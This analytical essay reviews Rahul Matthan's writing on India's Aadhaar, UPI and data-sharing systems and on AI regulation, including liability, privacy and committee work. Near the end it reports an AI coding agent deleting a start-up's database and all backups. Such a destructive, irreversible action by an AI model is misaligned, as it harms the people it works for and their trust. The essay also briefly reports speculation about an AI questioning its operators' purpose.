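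Later documents repeated the number without its caveats. iSPIRT's *Fast-Tracking Inclusion* presented it as about half a century of progress in "just under 8 years". Members of iSPIRT, an Indian technology group that promotes these systems, had collaborated on the original paper. According to The Week's *World Bank hails India's digital success story in G20 key document* (2023), the World Bank repeated the 47-year figure in September 2023 in a G20 document to which India's finance ministry had contributed.

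Having an account also doesn't mean using it. Varma raised this point with Matthan, citing work by their mutual friend Suyash Rai, a researcher at Carnegie India. Rai (2024) later published a longer challenge to what he considers a simplistic story of Aadhaar's success. Suryamurthy's *The illusion of inclusion* reports that the World Bank's 2021 survey found 78 per cent of Indian adults had an account, but a third of the accounts were inactive.

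Matthan replied that people must be using the new accounts because the money in them keeps growing. Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure, IMF says* gives 147.2 million Jan Dhan accounts holding 156.7 billion rupees in 2015, and 577.1 million holding 2.94 trillion rupees by March 2026. The average balance therefore rose from about 1,060 rupees to about 5,100, before adjusting for inflation. This partly supports his argument, but an average can rise while many accounts stay empty.

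UPI is much better evidence that people use what India has built. It handled 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, up 21 per cent in a year and worth 31.13 trillion rupees, according to Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21% To 24.72 Billion* (2026). When Matthan spoke to Iyer three years earlier, the monthly figure was about 10 billion. He once thought the system's target of a billion payments a day was ludicrous, but it now averages 824 million. The average payment is about 1,260 rupees, so much of this is everyday spending. However, the figures count payments rather than people, so they don't show who is still left out.

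### Critics of Aadhaar and DPI

Interviewers were mostly friendly to the book. Grand Tamasha's *Governing India's Digital Revolution*, a podcast episode from January 2024, introduced it as "an important new book". Varma had refused to use Digi Yatra, a face-recognition system at Indian airports, and said the book had taught him that the government was not using the system to track passengers. By March, Matthan (2024) was writing in *In Favour of DPI* that dissent had grown steadily louder.

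*The State and Software Capital* (Phenomenal World, 2025) recounts how enrolment in Aadhaar became a requirement for social services. In 2018 the Supreme Court let the government require it for welfare and income tax but not for bank accounts or phone connections. Before that ruling, the phone company Reliance Jio had required Aadhaar for its SIM cards, which Matthan and Ramann mention as an example of how quickly a company could sign people up. Varma told Matthan that he had held out until the government tied Aadhaar to his tax card, and that he still objected to the coercion. He did not press the point, and Matthan talked about how little information Aadhaar holds. That may reassure people worried about surveillance, but it does not give them a choice about enrolling. It is awkward that a system presented as consent-based rests on an identity number many people cannot refuse.

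**Exclusion.** Iyer told Matthan that hundreds of thousands of people were going without subsidised food because a fingerprint scan had failed or they had no Aadhaar number. Matthan replied that 1.37 billion people now had a number and that many early cases dated from the rollout. He said fingerprints were needed mainly to stop people enrolling twice. To collect rations, people could instead use a code sent to a phone, a printed QR code or a face match, though he admitted that ration shops would take time to adopt these. He also asked how many people had gone hungry before Aadhaar, when village elders could collect other people's rice and keep it.

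That is a fair question, but Matthan also says that critics can call the technology a failure only if it has harmed more people than it has helped. He concedes that such comparisons are very hard to prove. Even if the system helps most people, a family turned away from a ration shop has still lost its food. A rule that shops must hand over rations when a scan fails would help that family.

Matthan calls data breaches "a fact of life" that good design can only mitigate. He proposes federation, which keeps records at separate institutions, so that thieves who break into one hospital get only that hospital's records. The exception is the Aadhaar database, which holds biometric data centrally. Federation also does not remove the danger he warned of in 2010. If two hospitals and a shop all store the same person's Aadhaar number, a thief with all three files can link that person's records. D'Silva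 and colleagues, who admire the Indian system, still call its cyber security risks "immense".

Matthan says digital public infrastructure (DPI) would be an inefficient tool for a government that wanted to spy on people. He worries more about the government's access to phone networks. He also argues that a future repressive government would find DPI's underlying democratic principles harder to remove with each new layer, because everything built on top depends on them.

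This is true of removing a feature but less so of adding one. A government could add a way for police to search Aadhaar without breaking anything built on it, since banks would still receive their yes-or-no answers. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his praise of protocols as rules that regulators can change quickly. Perhaps he means that limits and settings are easy to change and the underlying design is not, but then early mistakes in that design are as hard to remove as early good choices.

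His evidence about the present government comes partly from his own experience. He worked on Aarogya Setu, India's Covid contact-tracing app, and told Iyer that officials would not have approved it without some privacy protections. He called this anecdotal and acknowledged that critics still thought the app took too much data.

Varma objected instead to having the state design the system at all. He pointed out that the internet's own protocols came from academics and hobbyists and beat a rival standard backed by governments. Matthan agreed that he would prefer that approach, but thought the first version needed a push from the state. He worries most that officials will fail to keep the protocols up to date. He suggests that a non-profit standards body should design later versions, but admits he is not certain how to keep companies from filling the standards with their own patents.

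Some legal rules depend too much on circumstances to put into code. Matthan's best examples all involve something a machine can check, such as a signature, an expiry date or a missing search function. A machine cannot check in the same way whether a lender treated an applicant fairly, or whether a new use of her data is close enough to the purpose she approved. DEPA can record the purpose, but a person has to judge whether the lender kept to it. Matthan partly answers this objection by insisting that statutes remain necessary. That also means the third way will work best for narrow technical rules, and regulators and courts will still have to decide the hardest questions in privacy law.

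### Committees and the G20

Matthan has also served on the Reserve Bank's household finance committee and advised the Ministry of Finance on DPI. India used its G20 presidency, from December 2022 to November 2023, to promote the approach abroad, so he was helping to promote it at about the time he published a book praising it. He wants other countries to copy the principles rather than the software.

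He also served on the committee on non-personal data, which the government set up in 2019 under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. Non-personal data is data that was never about an individual, such as weather readings, or data from which identifying details have been removed. The committee wanted to give others access to the non-personal data that companies keep to themselves. Its draft report of late 2020 proposed that companies list what they hold in a public directory. A "data trustee", either a government body or a non-profit, could then request some of this data on behalf of a community, for purposes such as health research or farming. A new authority would have to approve each shared dataset.

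Businesses objected to compulsory sharing. Matthan and Ramann call the plan novel but also report concerns about trade secrets and about people re-identifying individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Mishra and Agarwal (2026) write in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India* that the second concern has become more serious because AI tools make re-identification easier. They also find the role of the trustees and other intermediaries unclear and the privacy protections insufficient. They write that more than five years after the draft report, the framework still consists largely of government policies rather than binding law.

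## AI governance: his columns, his committee work and his view of the risks

Matthan ends each year with a column reviewing technology policy. In 2024 he had hoped to write about the data protection law coming into force, but this had not happened. According to his archive, Ex Machina (2025), digital public infrastructure and AI dominated the year instead. He has written regularly about AI since then, and he has sat on three official committees on how India should use and govern it.

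### What he expected in 2023

Matthan discussed the dangers of AI with Amit Varma in December 2023. He began by citing a podcast about old panics over inventions that now look harmless, such as the bicycle and the telegraph. He said that people repeat their fears, and that knowing earlier generations survived theirs should be some comfort. He still expected AI to cause harm, but thought the real harm would be one that nobody was preparing for, as with the horse dung of the 1890s.

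Varma asked what people would owe a machine that was their superior and demanded equal moral standing. Matthan thought the question made AI too human. He worried more that AI would become something people could not comprehend, and that they would matter to it no more than a fly matters to them. He saw no reason why such a system would want to destroy anyone. This is less reassuring than he made it sound, since people often kill flies without bearing them any ill will.

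He did not think language models were heading that way. He called them "autocomplete on steroids" and did not expect them to gain knowledge or the ability to do things. He borrowed an example from *The Book of Why*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A baby who knows what an orange is will not confuse it with an orange ball, even when seeing the ball for the first time. Matthan thought models that only predict what comes next lacked this ability to relate things that are similar but different. He thought medical AI had the same weakness. It could spot a malignant mark on the skin but could not work out that a mark was a grease stain.

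Matthan made an exception for mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back, amid rumours that a project called Q* could reason through mathematical problems. Matthan said that a model might answer a maths question because it had absorbed a million papers, but working out the answer from scratch would be "pretty scary". He thought such a system might also connect unrelated ideas and begin to ask what its human operators were for. If the board had removed Altman over such a system, he said, "I would completely endorse that decision." He had seen nothing to suggest that language models had got that far.

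AI has since proved major open theorems, an ability that Matthan said would worry him. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

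Matthan has clearly changed his mind about what AI models can do. In *An exponential phase of AI progress is finally upon us*, Matthan (2026) describes building his first app, a browser extension that shows an article one word at a time. The AI wrote it in one attempt and added a control for raising the speed, which he had not asked for. He went on to make a feed reader, a teleprompter and some phone games, although he cannot code. It is less clear whether he has become more worried. The word "finally" in the headline suggests he is pleased, but newspaper editors often write headlines, so the word may not be his.

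The dangers in his columns tend to be closer to daily life. In *Letter from 2035*, Matthan (2025) imagines looking back on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. They begin by scheduling meetings and writing emails, and people come to rely on them without much thought. He wants the law and society to settle the role of agents before that happens. In a summary posted the same week, he wrote that nobody can predict which path AI will take, but that people who stay alert to the consequences of today's choices can still limit the damage.

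This fits his view of history better than his reassurance to Varma does. People depended on cars long before they worried about the climate, so a regulator who waits for proof of harm may find that people can no longer do without the technology. But a month before the letter, he had argued for "incremental regulation" that keeps pace with technology. The two positions are compatible only if the first rules come early. For instance, a legislature could decide who must pay for an AI agent's mistaken purchase while most people still do their own shopping.

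### Liability for unpredictable systems

Matthan proposed a rule for AI systems' mistakes in a column of 27 November 2024, which Mint printed as *Our legislative frameworks must adapt to the rise of AI* and he archived as *AI Liability*. A language model gives the statistically likely answer, so it will sometimes be wrong however carefully its developer built it. He argues that the law sets limits on conduct and holds anyone who crosses them liable, which suits a factory whose machines do the same thing every time but not a system whose next answer nobody can determine in advance.

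He would therefore excuse developers for one-off failures. If a system kept producing harmful output, the people responsible for it would receive notice and a chance to change it, and they would be liable only if they failed to do so. His one exception is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where he thinks stricter liability may be right because a model can explain dangerous information to someone without the training to find or understand it.

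Matthan also says that developers should not try to eliminate "hallucinations", the false statements that models output as fact, because the same guesswork produces the unexpected connections that make AI useful. That may be true when a model is used to suggest research ideas, but a pharmacist asking about a dose loses nothing by getting "I don't know" instead of a guess.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with the 2017 accountability model, under which a bank would be responsible even for a biased result that nobody intended. Both versions give companies a chance to repair their systems, but the earlier one would also have compensated the woman whom the bank's algorithm refused because of her caste. Under the later one, the bank could call her refusal a one-off, and she would bear the loss. Matthan objects that the law punishes developers for something they cannot fully control, but a law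 can make a company pay for damage without treating it as a wrongdoer, as many countries already do with defective products.

An applicant sees only one refusal, so the lender, which sees thousands, is better placed to notice a pattern. In a column two months later, Matthan welcomed a plan for companies to report AI incidents so that others could learn from them, without trying to find fault. Such reports could reveal the pattern. But if a report also counted as notice, it would expose the company to liability for the next failure, which would give companies a reason not to report. His scheme needs a rule that separates reporting from notice.

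Most technology companies would welcome this proposal, unlike the 2017 one, so his work for such companies is more relevant to how people read it.

### Data minimisation and cognitive liberty

In *Our data privacy safeguards could also go against us*, Matthan (2025) returns to privacy law with AI in mind. He traces the law's main rules to *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 US government report. Its principles required organisations to give notice, obtain consent, collect only the data they needed for a stated purpose and use it only for that purpose. Europe's GDPR and India's DPDP Act still follow these principles.

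He argues that these limits made sense when storage and computing power were scarce. Few organisations could process personal data on a large scale, and they had to be selective anyway, so the limits added little burden. Now an AI model may find something valuable in data that nobody had a reason to keep, but a company that collects only the minimum won't have that data. Matthan concludes that keeping personal data from innovators may reduce what people gain from AI.

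The history can support the opposite conclusion. If few organisations in the 1970s could do much harm with personal data and thousands can now, the case for limiting collection has become stronger. Matthan acknowledged some of this danger in a March 2025 column on insurance, where he wrote that more data lets insurers price risk accurately and reward careful customers, but that taking this too far could lead to a surveillance society.

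Four months after the column on safeguards, Matthan (2025) warned in *Do not let mind-reading AI violate our cognitive liberty* about what AI companies do with the data they have. He repeated his view that big data made notice and consent "increasingly meaningless" and added that AI had made things worse. Its builders paid little attention to getting prior consent or limiting data to specific uses, and a chat window encourages people to confide more than they otherwise would. He expects the next systems to go further. "Cognitive liberty" means a person's right to control their own mind, including who may look into it. The American law professor Nita Farahany argued for such a right in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023).

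In May, Matthan described purpose limits as an obstacle to AI, and in September he complained that AI companies had ignored them. The two columns are consistent if the law regulates what companies do with data instead of how much they collect. A company could collect a lot of data and learn from it, but could not use it to work out what a particular person is thinking. This approach is close to his accountability model.

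This approach works less well for brain data than for loans. Suppose a company sells a headband that records brain activity during sleep. The company could use the recordings to train a model that detects sleep disorders, but they might also reveal a wearer's anxiety or drinking. A rejected borrower knows that the bank refused her, while a wearer whose anxiety has been exposed may never find out, and so cannot complain. For data this intimate, the old rule of not collecting it may be the only protection that a regulator can check.

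### Three committees

The Future of Privacy Forum lists Matthan as a member of AI committees for the Reserve Bank, the IT ministry and the National Health Authority. He is also on an expert panel at the Frontier Tech Hub of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

The Reserve Bank of India set up its committee on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI) in December 2024, chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay. It reported in August 2025 with seven principles, which it called "sutras", and 26 recommendations. It asked banks to adopt AI policies approved by their boards, and said supervisors should be lenient about a first or isolated AI error if the bank had taken proper precautions, but not about repeated errors. The proposal on leniency is close to what Matthan wrote in a column the month before the committee began, but another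 member could have suggested it. Unlike the column, the committee kept banks liable for their customers' losses.

The Reserve Bank has since become stricter about the risks. It gave banks until 30 June 2026 to submit board-approved assessments of their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter for privacy professionals. That month the Reserve Bank also published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including those that banks buy from other companies.

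India's IT ministry published a first report on AI regulation for comment in January 2025. According to Somatirtha's *India Adopts Hands-Off AI Governance to Boost Innovation*, a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras then wrote the India AI Governance Guidelines, which replaced that report. The government released the guidelines on 5 November 2025. EnterpriseAM lists Trilegal among the participants, along with NITI Aayog, Microsoft Research India and iSPIRT. Amlan Mohanty was the lead writer, according to the author's note in his *Governing AI Agents* (2026), so Matthan should not be credited with the wording.

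The committee adapted the Reserve Bank panel's seven sutras and relied on existing laws instead of proposing a new one. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, described the aim as "encouraging innovation first while ensuring accountability through adaptive oversight". That December, a junior minister told Parliament that the Guidelines do not allow the unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems (ANI, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment*, 2025). But the Guidelines are not a statute, so a company that deployed such a system would face a penalty only if it also broke an existing law.

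The National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme and its electronic records system, appointed Matthan to its committee on a strategy for AI in healthcare. He had already written about the limits of consent in those records. Healthcare is a good test of his argument about data minimisation. A model that reads chest scans must be trained on scans from many patients, most of whom agreed to be scanned only for their own treatment. Strict purpose limits would keep those scans out of the training data, and the model might then work less well for future patients.

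### What "techno-legal" means for AI

Ministers describe India's AI policy as "techno-legal", meaning that it writes legal rules into technology as well as statute. In January 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw explained the approach as legislation combined with Indian-made technical tools that produce safeguards a court would accept (Patel, 2026, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*).

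Rules in force since February 2026 require platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. A later draft, described in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, would also require platforms to embed a permanent identifier in it. If a fake video of a politician spread, investigators could use the identifier to find out which AI system had made it. People could get around this by filming a screen and posting the copy, or by using a model on their own computer that adds no identifier. The Editors Guild of India and other press bodies asked the government to withdraw the draft amendments, which they called a threat to press freedom.

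Matthan generally supports measures of this kind in *The Third Way*, but in his January 2025 column on the ministry's first report, *The Report on AI Regulation*, he objected to the report's heavy reliance on them. The report proposed giving everyone who builds or runs an AI system a permanent identity and recording their activities through DEPA's consent artefact, so that officials could trace who was to blame for a harm. Matthan wrote that the idea "makes my skin crawl". Consent managers cannot establish permanent identities, and DEPA's designers deliberately kept them from reading the data they carry. To trace liability, the government would have to remove that restriction, which is the feature of DEPA he most admires.

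### Critics of light regulation

Matthan agreed with the first report's main finding, that India needed no separate law for AI. He also supported its plans for a coordinating committee across ministries and a technical secretariat. The government set up two similar bodies in April 2026.

He argues for a light touch because of what India stands to gain from AI. Rich countries can do without some of AI's benefits, he wrote, because for them it improves a society that already works well. In India it may be the only quick way to reach people whom public services have missed, so he thinks the country should accept more risk than Europe or America would. But those same people would bear much of that risk. A poor Indian family that loses a benefit through an AI error has less to fall back on than a European family, and less chance of hiring a lawyer.

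Lack of redress is also the main complaint in SCC Online's *human-centric AI legislative framework in India* (2026), a legal critique of the Guidelines. It argues that users get no recourse for damage, while companies face heavy compliance work but no clear limits on what they may build. ThePrint describes a paper on consumer law that examines who is responsible when an AI system trained on biased data rejects a loan applicant, almost the same example Matthan used in 2017. The paper also discusses PocketOS, a software start-up whose founder said in April 2026 that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's database and all its backups. Under Matthan's liability scheme, this would probably count as a one-off, and PocketOS would have to bear the loss.

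Other critics think the government has the wrong priorities. In *Aligning AI with the Public Interest*, published in India Today, Aneja (2026) wrote that the techno-legal approach "falls noticeably short". Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, who run the research organisation IT for Change, call India's approach "market-first" in its *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*. They heard much talk of equitable AI at India's 2026 summit but found the communities concerned missing from it. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, want a comprehensive law that protects workers. Mint's editorial *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) was more favourable, calling the Guidelines a pragmatic step whose results would show whether India needed a dedicated law.

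The government soon reconsidered. On 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law for AI because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. On 9 July Krishnan said that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting, as Nadkarni reported in August. Courts were already addressing some questions under existing law. Matthan had long wanted Parliament to amend the Copyright Act so that developers could train models on published work. In July the Delhi High Court took the preliminary view that the Act's fair dealing exception already covered OpenAI's storage of a news agency's articles for training.

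A new statute would reverse the position Matthan endorsed in January 2025, that existing laws could cope with AI, but it might also give him the change in liability rules he wants. Seven weeks earlier, he had written that India must rethink liability because existing laws did not fit AI. Guidelines cannot stop an injured person from suing over a developer's first mistake, so if Matthan wants courts to excuse such mistakes, Parliament will probably have to pass a law.
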